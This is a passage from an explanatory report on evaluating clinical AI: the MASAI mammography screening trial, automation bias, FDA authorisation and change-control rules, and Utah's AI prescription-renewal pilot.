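| | False positives | 1.5% (1.4–1.7) | 1.5% (1.4–1.7) | no difference |
| | Readings | 46,345 | 83,231 | 44.3% fewer |
| 2025, 105,915 women | Cancers detected per 1,000 | 6.4 (5.7–7.1) | 5.0 (4.4–5.6) | ratio 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
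| | Readings | | | 44.2% fewer |
| 2026, final | Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) | ratio 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| | Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) | P = 0.031 |
| | Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | no difference |

A confidence interval (CI) is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. In 2023, the lower end of the interval for the detection ratio was 1.0, so the extra cancers detected could have been due to chance. By 2025, chance had become a very unlikely explanation.

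The saving in work looks larger as a percentage than in hours. Lång and colleagues counted readings but did not time them. They estimate that the 36,886 readings avoided would have taken one radiologist 4.6 months, at 50 examinations an hour. If every woman in the 2023 analysis had been in the AI group, the programme would have saved a bit over half of one full-time post. It is not yet clear whether that would cover the cost of the software. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* quotes Lång as saying that the team is still working on the cost-effectiveness analysis.

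### How much worse would have been acceptable

The designers of a non-inferiority trial fix a margin in advance, which is the largest loss they would accept in exchange for the benefit. The new method passes only if every value in the confidence interval for the loss is smaller than the margin. They need a margin because no trial can prove that two methods are exactly equal. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a trial of 1,000 women would have only one or two interval cancers on average and would rarely detect a difference in any outcome.

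The trial's public registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), set the margin at 20% more interval cancers than in the control group. The control rate turned out to be 1.76 per 1,000 women, so the limit was about 2.1 per 1,000. The designers would therefore have accepted up to 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women in return for the reduction in reading.

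The observed ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading was non-inferior because the upper limit was below the non-inferiority margin of 1.2. Superiority would have required the whole interval to be below 1. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the data are also compatible with an 18% increase.

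AI-supported reading passed the test narrowly. The rates and group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. By the standard approximation for a ratio of two rates, two or three more in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit of the ratio's confidence interval past 1.2. With so few cancers, a method exactly as good as standard reading would usually have failed this test. AI-supported reading passed because its interval cancer rate happened to be somewhat lower.

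No statistical test can show whether 20% was the right margin. Lång and colleagues say they chose it by weighing interval cancers against workload. A programme with plenty of radiologists might reasonably reject that trade-off, while one that cannot staff double reading might accept a wider margin.

### When the advice is wrong

MASAI measured the average result of good and bad advice together. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of bad advice alone. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, the standard set of categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

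| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is close to *d* in the review-cost formula, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects, which is rarely measured this directly. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the experiment. It gives the top group's average experience as more than 15 years. The five readers in that group were still wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

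The size of the effect does not carry over to a clinic, because nobody's health depended on the answers. Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment also does not show how these radiologists would have done without one. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. A lower error rate could make the effect smaller, but it could also make it larger, because readers who rarely see a mistake have less reason to look for one.

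Experience protected readers better in a similar study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When AI gave false findings on scans without an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of those scans unremarkable, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable with or without AI. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

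The more worrying error in MASAI is a low AI score for a cancer, because the low score also removes the second reader. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The study was small and its designers deliberately included many AI errors in the test set, but the result weakens the case for relying on the remaining reader to catch what the software misses.

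### Whether the remaining reader is an independent check

Two checks are independent when a failure of one does not make a failure of the other more likely. MASAI's designers did not try to make the radiologist's reading independent of the AI's risk score. Lång and colleagues write that they wanted to take advantage of the bias that AI introduces. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on examinations they knew were low-risk and to search harder on those they knew were high-risk. This is sensible when the score is right, but if the AI scores an examination with a tumour as low-risk, the only radiologist who reads it may look less carefully.

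The 2023 figures for the AI group give some idea of how readers used their freedom to disagree.

| Risk score | Examinations | Women recalled | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 259 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 181 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 416 | 208 | 14 |
| No score (software failure) | 306 | 5 | 0 | – |

The radiologists used their own judgement as well as the software's scores. The software put 490 examinations in its highest-risk group, and the radiologists had been told to recall all of these women except in cases of obvious false alarm. They recalled only 189, of whom 136 had cancer. They also recalled 259 women with scores of 1 to 7, though some of those had reported a lump or another symptom.

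The table also shows why dropping the second reader can be rational. Suppose a second reader would have added one cancer in twelve among the low and middle scores, as in screening generally. Second readers would then have found about three more cancers in this group, with more than 10,000 extra readings for each.

Lång and colleagues conclude that access to the scores did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, because the false positive rate stayed the same. This is weak support, since an unchanged rate suggests only that the scores did not cause needless recalls. False reassurance is the more dangerous bias, and only interval cancers could reveal it. The 2026 result is therefore much better evidence, but it is a net figure, so extra cancers caught among the high scores could hide extra cancers missed among the low ones.

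The trial could not compare women with the same score in the two groups because it did not run the software on the control group's images. Lång told AuntMinnie that the team is now doing so, to test whether AI reduces false negatives in high-risk examinations and false positives in low-risk ones. The team is also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible on the earlier mammogram.

The comparison with double reading also needs care, because the second reader in Malmö already knew the first reader's verdict. Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. The human check that MASAI removed was therefore not fully independent either, and a programme whose two readers work separately might lose more by removing it.

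Readers were more independent of the AI in ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* summarises. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI result, and any examination the AI scored above a set threshold went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had picked it out. This protects the readers' judgement, but both still read every examination, and MASAI was meant to reduce the reading.

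In the RSNA release, Dratsch suggests some cheaper protections, such as displaying the system's confidence level, teaching users how it reaches its results, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The evidence for training is not encouraging so far. Sánchez reports a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model still made their reasoning worse. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether the course helped a little.

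### Overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have troubled the patient, who then gets treatment she did not need. The 2023 analysis gave some cause for concern about this, because radiologists found 60 in situ cancers in the AI group and 38 in the control group. In situ cancers have not spread into surrounding tissue, and the low-grade ones may never do so. The proportional increase in invasive cancers was much smaller, with 184 in the AI group and 165 in the control group.

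*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, argues that the additional cancers in the larger 2025 analysis suggest benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The argument is partly convincing, but a small invasive tumour found in an elderly woman might never have harmed her.

In the final results, AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only 0.2 fewer appeared afterwards as interval cancers. Chance aside, this rough comparison suggests that most of the remaining 1.2 are cancers that ordinary screening would have found in a later round, or cancers that would never have surfaced. Detecting the first kind earlier may well save lives, while detecting the second kind does only harm. The interval cancers in the AI group were also less often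 invasive (75 against 89) and less often large or advanced (38 against 48). This favours the first explanation, although the numbers are small and the differences were not formally tested.

The next screening round should help show the extent of overdiagnosis, which is still unknown. If AI mostly brings diagnoses forward, that round should find fewer cancers, and Lång and colleagues raise the possibility that the excess of in situ cancers will level off in this way. The team plans to study that round and the longer-term incidence of advanced cancers.

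### Loss of skill

Another objection is that radiologists who rely on the software will get worse at reading without it. The most direct evidence comes from a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez appraises. Four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible adenomas, which are growths that can turn into bowel cancer. The study examined only procedures that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without the AI. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after.

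The drop of 6 percentage points has a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A change in the patients or the season is more plausible, because the study was not randomised. Sánchez treats the study as an early signal and notes that it cannot show whether any loss lasts or occurs in other specialties.

MASAI was unlikely to detect such a loss because its radiologists were randomly assigned to the control group for about half of their sessions and so kept practising without AI. A programme that switched completely to AI-supported reading would not give them that practice. It would also have far fewer readings for training beginners, and the trial allowed only radiologists with more than two years' experience to read alone.

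### From Malmö to other programmes

MASAI tested one version of one product, on one manufacturer's mammography machines, in a single reading unit. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience. Sweden screens women every eighteen months to two years, while Britain invites them every three years, which gives a missed tumour longer to grow. These limits do not make the result wrong, but another programme would have to assume that its own readers and machines perform similarly.

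Larger deployments had results similar to MASAI's, but their designs were weaker. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives figures from a German study of 463,094 women, in which detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, at a nearly unchanged recall rate. In Denmark's programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI was introduced, and the reading workload fell by a third. Neither study randomised women, so differences between the groups may account for part of the gain. In Britain, a different product, MIA, could raise detection by 10.4%, according to *AI breast cancer screening detects 10% more cases whilst cutting radiologist workload by third* (Pickover, 2026).

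*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), an evaluation of Google's mammography system in the NHS, gives the most useful warning about relying on tests with old data. On 115,973 old mammograms with 39 months of follow-up, the system caught 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader caught 43.7%, though the system's specificity was slightly lower. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without affecting anyone's care. The new data differed enough from the old that they had to reset the threshold at which the system flags a case.

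A shift like that would matter a great deal under MASAI's rules, because the score threshold determines who gets a second reader. Transpara's makers had calibrated each score to cover about a tenth of examinations. In Malmö, 21% of examinations received the lowest score and only 7.2% the highest, so fewer women had double reading than intended.

Software updates raise the same problem. Lång and colleagues are keeping the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run later versions on them and compare the scores with what happened to the women. This takes far less time and effort than another trial, which would again need about 100,000 women and, judging by this one, nearly five years. Testing on the old images can show whether a new version ranks them better, but not how a radiologist reading alone will respond to its scores.

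## US approval of AI medical devices, and of changes to them

In the United States, a company usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell AI software for diagnosing or treating disease. By July 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, according to TechTarget. Companies often want to change their software after authorisation, and the FDA has to decide which changes to review.

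### Three routes to the market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I products, such as bandages, carry little risk. Class II includes most diagnostic software. Class III is for devices such as pacemakers, whose failure can kill. The route to market depends on the class and on whether a similar device is already on sale.

| Route | Typical product | What the company has to show | Usual evidence |
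|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Class II, with a similar device on sale | "Substantial equivalence" to that device | Laboratory and software tests, sometimes with clinical data |
| De Novo classification | A new kind of device with low to moderate risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, given the controls that FDA sets | Tests of the device itself, often including a clinical study |
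| Premarket approval | Class III | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Clinical trials, and a manufacturing process that meets FDA's quality rules |

In a 510(k) review, the older device is called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. For example, a second company selling chest X-ray software could compare its product with the first company's on archived images. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that nearly all AI devices have come through this route. The route does not require a prospective human study, in which researchers enrol patients first and then test the device on them.

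### The IDx-DR trial

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that it allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the image. IDx-DR detects diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. The condition can cause blindness, but doctors can treat it if they find it early.

Jones Day's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device* (2018) describes a device that checks photographs of the eyes for retinopathy. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph both eyes and upload the pictures, and the device returns a result within minutes. It recommends that patients with more than mild retinopathy see an eye specialist and that the others be tested again in a year. The device operates autonomously, but a physician still passes on the result and arranges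 any referral.

There was no predicate, so the company, IDx, used the De Novo route and ran a prospective trial. The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten US primary care sites between January and July 2017 (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*). Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye operated the cameras after four hours of training.

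A certified photographer then took a second set of pictures of each patient, using a better imaging method. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the software's result, and their majority verdict was the reference standard.

IDx paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was a shareholder, director and employee of the company. To guard against bias, one outside firm locked the software before the trial and denied IDx access to both the software and the results until the data were final. Another outside firm managed the data and monitored the sites. IDx therefore could not change the software during the trial or stop the trial when the results looked favourable.

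The investigators had discussed their targets with FDA beforehand.

| Measure | Target | Value the statistical test had to rule out | Result (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 75% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2) |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7) |

The system's estimated sensitivity and specificity both exceeded the superiority endpoints, as Abràmoff and colleagues say, but the confidence interval for sensitivity extends below the 85% target. The trial therefore showed that the true sensitivity was very likely above 75%, but not whether it was above 85%. The specificity result was clearer because its whole interval was above the target.

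The software found 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild retinopathy and missed 25. The misses are less worrying because it found all 16 patients with the most advanced form, but it also missed 3 of the 19 patients in whom a more detailed scan showed swelling at the centre of the retina.

These figures cover 819 patients. Of the 892 who completed the procedures, 40 had no complete grading from Wisconsin. If the software was wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would fall to 80.7%. The software could not use the images of another 33 patients, 10 of whom had the disease. If clinics sent those 10 home without follow-up, they would find only 83% of patients with the disease (173 of 208), so the instructions for handling unusable images matter about as much as the algorithm.

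The positive predictive value was 73%, but it would be lower in many clinics because the investigators had partly recruited patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to get enough cases. In a clinic where 10% of patients had the disease, the corrected sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 51%, so about half the referrals would be unnecessary. FDA did not consider unnecessary referrals a serious risk, because people with diabetes should see an eye specialist every year anyway. It also reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly, so a repeat test could catch a case that the first one missed.

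The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, restricts the test to the kind of patient and the one camera model used in the trial. Clinics need to retest or refer anyone who gets no result. The software does not test for glaucoma or other eye diseases, so a negative result does not mean the eyes are healthy.

The De Novo decision also created a new category of device, with "special controls" for later products. Their makers must supply clinical data, measure how results vary between operators and cameras, and test whether user training works. A 510(k) for a later eye test can therefore require more than a paper comparison with an existing device. FDA took 199 days to decide on one such test, AEYE-DS, in 2022, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* record. IDx-DR, which had an expedited review (University of Iowa Research Park, 2018), took 89 days.

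### When the model changes after clearance

The IDx-DR trial tested one locked version. Retraining a model can change its answers on any image, including those it used to get right, and its results can get worse for one group of patients even if they improve on average. Leaving the model unchanged is also risky, because drift can make it less accurate.

Under the ordinary rules, a company needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This can be slow. A later IDx-DR submission took 181 days in 2021, and the next took 269 days in 2022, according to 510k Database, which copies FDA's records.

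In December 2022 Congress allowed another way to get changes approved, the predetermined change control plan. The company describes the changes it plans to make and how it will test them. FDA reviews this plan together with the device, and the company can then make those changes without asking again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025, sets out what the agency expects, mostly as nonbinding recommendations.

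Suppose a company sells an eye test that works with camera A and expects clinics to want the cheaper camera B.

1. The company describes the change. FDA accepts three main kinds: better performance from retraining on new data, new inputs such as another make of camera, and some changes in use, such as for a particular group within the original patient population. The device has to keep its intended use. Here, the company plans to retrain the model once so that it accepts images from camera B, and to send the same update to every clinic. If the software were to retrain itself automatically, or differently at each clinic, the plan would have to say so.

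2. The company writes a test protocol with four parts: how it will collect and manage the data, how it will retrain the model, how it will measure performance, and how it will deliver the update and inform users. FDA wants test images that played no part in training, generally from several different sites. The company sets two pass marks. On camera B, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity must be at least 82%. On camera A, sensitivity must not fall by more than 2 percentage points. It would set similar marks for specificity.

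3. The company assesses the benefits and risks. Camera B would bring the test to more clinics, but its images might hide small haemorrhages. The company has to explain how its tests would reveal this.

4. FDA reviews the plan with the original application. If the two sides cannot fix a weak plan, the company can withdraw it and FDA can still authorise the device.

5. After clearance, the company retrains the model and tests it. On camera B, it finds 264 of 300 patients with the disease, a sensitivity of 88% with a lower limit of about 84%. But on camera A its sensitivity has fallen from 88% to 84%. The update fails, and the company keeps the old version in use.

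6. The company retrains again on a mixture of images from both cameras. The new version passes every test on fresh data. The company documents the results, updates the labelling and releases it. FDA does not review these results before the release.

The need for a new review depends on both the change itself and how the company carries it out.

| What the company wants to do | New submission? |
|---|---|
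| Release the version that passed every test | No |
| Release the version that failed on camera A | Very likely, because it did not follow the protocol |
| Relax a pass mark | Generally yes, because this alters the plan |
| Add camera C, which the plan does not mention | Yes, if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
| Detect glaucoma as well | Yes, because this changes the intended use |

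The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) also stresses that the company must implement the changes exactly as the plan prescribes. If the company departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

The plan moves most of the checking to the company. FDA examines the method once, and the company judges each result and keeps the records. This is reasonable if the pass marks are strict and the company tests honestly, but an outsider may have trouble telling whether both are true. One danger is that the company could keep trying new versions until one passes by luck. A version with a true sensitivity of only 82% would have about a 2.5% chance of passing the camera B test. If the company tried ten such versions on separate samples, the chance that at least one passed would be 22%. A good protocol would limit the number of attempts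 or require stronger evidence after each failure.

The law does prevent one kind of gradual decline. A competitor that uses the eye test as a predicate must compare its product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan, unless FDA has since cleared a changed version in a new submission. FDA also recommends that labels describe the plan and each change that affects users. Otherwise, a clinic that tested the old version on its patients would not know that its own testing was out of date.

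### Recalls and missing clinical tests

Lee and colleagues looked for signs that clearance misses faults. In November 2024 they checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database. They used the FDA's public summaries to sort the devices into those with no reported clinical validation, those tested on existing data, and those tested in a prospective trial.

Sixty devices (6.3%) were recalled, in a total of 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general. At the end of the study, 108 events remained unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

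Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for manufacturer type, medical specialty and clearance period. For example, if 4% of validated devices had a recall, about 10% of the others would have had one. Recalls were more strongly linked to company type. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recall events, and their devices had 5.9 times the odds of a recall.

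Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure for faster launches may explain this. Another possible reason is that large companies sell more units to more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault. The analysis did not adjust for the number of units in use, which could also explain some of the apparent effect of missing validation.

Recalls are also a rough measure of whether the AI works. A recall can mean a correction in the field, and not every fault in an AI device lies in the model. The count includes, for example, 14 recalls for physical hazards and 13 for biochemical ones. The study counts each pairing of a recall number with a device separately, so one fault in several related products counts several times. But it leaves out software updates that weren't labelled as recalls, and a model that misses more cases than expected without anyone noticing may never be recalled. Devices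 cleared after 2022 had also had little time to accumulate recalls.

The association between missing validation and recalls is plausible, but it does not show that requiring a trial would have prevented the recalls, because a company that validates carefully may also write better software. Among recalled devices, those with a prospective trial averaged 2.0 recall events each, those tested on existing data averaged 1.9, and those with no reported validation averaged 3.4. These averages are no evidence that prospective trials prevent more recalls than tests on existing data. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

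The IDx-DR trial gives better evidence for testing devices in clinics. The software had a sensitivity of 87% in the trial, whereas an almost identical version had reached 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to the stricter reference standard, the novice photographers and a less selective choice of patients. The software missed 25 of the trial's 198 patients with the disease, and would have missed 6 at the laboratory sensitivity.

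### Software that FDA does not review

Some clinical software does not count as a medical device at all. Congress created this exemption in 2016, and FDA issued new guidance on it on January 6, 2026. To qualify, software has to meet four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
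- It supports a health care professional's decisions or makes recommendations to one.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that he or she need not rely primarily on it.

By these criteria, software that reads mammograms or photographs of the retina is a device, because it analyses images. Alerts about drug interactions and ranked lists of treatment options can be exempt, according to CITI Program. A sepsis alarm is harder to classify because it can work from the patient's record without reading images, but JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* lists time-critical use among the features that can bring software back under FDA's oversight. Software that acts without a professional, such as AI that renews prescriptions, is hard to fit under an exemption for advice to professionals.

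The main change in 2026 concerns software that gives one recommendation instead of several options. Mondaq's *Digital Health Policy* explains that FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The law has not changed, so FDA could reverse this policy without new legislation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency has not defined "clinically appropriate". This gap is serious because software can make its worst errors by recommending one option when another was right, and a doctor who sees only one option has less reason to consider the other.

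Lawyers disagree about how far the policy has moved. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulatory shift, since many existing policies remain. Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) describes a more deregulatory approach, citing leniency for certain prediction software. On the same day, FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) notes that FDA made these changes without first seeking public comment, which it describes as unusual.

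Under the fourth criterion, a doctor's ability to review a recommendation substitutes for FDA's review. The mammography experiment with deliberately wrong suggestions gives reason to doubt that this is an adequate substitute, because the radiologists could examine every image themselves and still often made mistakes. A vendor could meet the criterion without measuring how often doctors correct its software's errors.

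### Monitoring after authorisation

Once a device is on sale, FDA relies mainly on its maker to report problems. Companies must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Companies whose devices have premarket approval also file periodic reports, which cover changes too small to need a new submission. FDA expects a change control plan to include "real-world monitoring plans as applicable", but this wording leaves unclear when monitoring plans are needed. FDA can also require a company to notify it if a device does not work as intended under the plan.

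This system is better at finding sudden failures than gradual ones. If an eye test starts missing more cases, the patients it misses go home with a negative result, and most will not notice anything for months or years. To detect the change, someone would have to send a random sample of patients with negative results to a specialist. In the IDx-DR trial, 4.3% of such patients had the disease. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise to 8%, a monitoring programme would need to re-examine about 290 of them. One clinic might find that too expensive, but a manufacturer could spread the cost across all its customers.

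### Too slow or too lenient

One argument against more review is that some patients now get no examination. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes checked as often as recommended. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found only 33% to 73% of cases, measured against the same standard. A clinic without an eye specialist may do more harm by waiting for a better test than by using one that misses an eighth of cases. FDA commissioner Marty Makary said the 2026 guidance was meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

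The harm from delay depends on what testing patients can get in the meantime. Suppose a group of clinics could use a device with 87% sensitivity to test 2,000 people a year who otherwise get no eye examination, and 10% of them have the disease. If the device's first authorisation came 269 days late, about 128 cases would be found later. If the same delay held up an update that raised sensitivity to 90%, the clinics would miss about 4 more cases during the wait, because they could still use the old version. The case for fast authorisation is therefore much stronger for a device with no substitute than for a routine update.

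Critics reply that many devices reach patients with too little evidence. Tinglong Dai, the recall study's senior author, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials. The comparison between recalled and never-recalled devices supports his concern, though the figure for recalled devices is weak evidence on its own, since most never-recalled devices may not have had trials either. Dai proposes requiring proper human studies before clearance, or granting approvals that expire unless evidence shows that the device works (Optometry Times, 2025). He has worked unpaid on several studies with Digital Diagnostics, which now sells IDx-DR.

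Some human studies can be done quickly. IDx enrolled its 900 patients in seven months, because expert readers could establish the right answer from pictures taken at the same visit. In the Swedish mammography trial, researchers had to wait for missed cancers to appear. Requiring prospective trials would therefore cause a fairly short delay for tests like IDx-DR and a much longer one for cancer screening. Expiring approvals would be better for tests that take longer to evaluate, provided that someone collected the follow-up data and hospitals had a substitute ready if the approval lapsed.

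## Generative AI in clinical work: Utah's prescription pilot and the veterans' hospitals

Generative AI produces new text or images at a user's request. Because it can write almost anything, it is harder to specify and test than a system that gives one of a few fixed answers, such as a test for eye disease. Two American public bodies have allowed generative systems in clinical work in very different ways. Utah allowed one company's software to renew prescriptions for listed drugs, with a doctor checking every renewal at first. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to military veterans, gave its clinical staff general-purpose chat tools and largely left each user to check the output.

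### How an AI renewal works in Utah

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree to suspend particular state rules for a company temporarily while it monitors how the company's AI performs. In October 2025 the Office and the state's licensing division signed such an agreement with Doctronic, a telehealth company, and the state announced the pilot in January 2026. The Office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets a 12-month term, with one possible extension of up to 12 months.

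The software can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The drug list has 192 entries, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Some drugs on the list may still need laboratory tests. The memo names kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug, and proposes blood tests for patients who take chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug.

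A renewal goes through five steps:

1. The patient opens an account and proves his or her identity through an outside service.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the name, drug and dose.
3. The software looks the patient up in Surescripts, a network that shares prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor licensed in Utah takes over.
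4. The software asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests.
5. It either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or escalates the case to a doctor.

Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

The fourth step relies heavily on what the patient knows. The Office acknowledges in its memo that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected but doesn't reliably show blood results, blood pressure or a new diagnosis. For example, a patient who doesn't know that his kidneys are failing can't tell the software.

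### Releasing the software in stages

The agreement reduces human review in three stages.

| Stage | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, and a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

The biggest change comes between the first two stages. In stage 1 a doctor can stop a bad renewal, but in stage 2 the patient may already have the pills when the doctor finds the mistake. In stage 3 the system operates autonomously, with spot checks. If Doctronic issued 10,000 renewals a month and 10 were seriously wrong, the monthly sample would contain, on average, at most one of those 10.

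*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes the first stage as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would be 2,250 across the nine classes on the list. The signed agreement specifies only 250 patients in total, or about 1.3 for each listed drug.

The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure in stage 1, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no threshold for any of these measures. The state says Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving on. Without thresholds, officials will have to decide what counts as consistent after seeing the results. The change plans that federal regulators accept for medical devices are stricter, because the company has to commit to its acceptance criteria beforehand.

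### What 250 patients without an error would establish

Suppose doctors check one renewal for each of the first 250 patients and find no serious errors. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the serious error rate is 3/250, or 1.2%, which is 12 errors per 1,000 renewals. If they also found none in one renewal for each of the next 1,000 patients, the bound would fall to 3/1,250, or 0.24%.

The first figure is a little too low, because a case that the software escalates does not test its renewal decisions. In the early results, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases. At that rate, only 180 of the 250 cases would count as trials, and the bound would rise to 1.7%.

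Results from 250 patients provide much less evidence about individual drugs. If 10 of the patients took blood thinners and none had a problem, the error rate for those drugs could still be as high as 26%, and a mistake with a blood thinner could cause a fatal bleed.

Stage 1 can still catch a system that often fails. Software that made a serious error in 5% of renewals would almost certainly make at least one in 250 trials. But a doctor has to recognise the error from the information available, and some errors, such as a missed decline in kidney function, may show up only after the review.

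### Accuracy before and during the pilot

Doctronic's proposal to the state relied on a study that its founders co-wrote, covering 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The software's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The study found no clinical hallucinations (invented facts), which puts the upper bound on their rate at 0.6%. When the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers judged that the software had performed better in 36.1% of cases.

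This is weak evidence for prescription renewals. An urgent-care patient comes with a new complaint and can describe it. The safety of a renewal depends more on what has changed since the last appointment, which the patient may not have noticed. Agreement between the AI and a clinician also doesn't show that either was right.

The pilot has produced more relevant figures. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the state's results for the first five months. When the software recommended renewal, reviewing doctors agreed in 91% of cases and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other 9%. When it escalated a case, they found the escalation appropriate 69% of the time and overcautious 31% of the time. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

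| Software's decision | Doctor thought a routine renewal was fine | Doctor thought the case needed more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Escalate | 87 | 193 | 280 |

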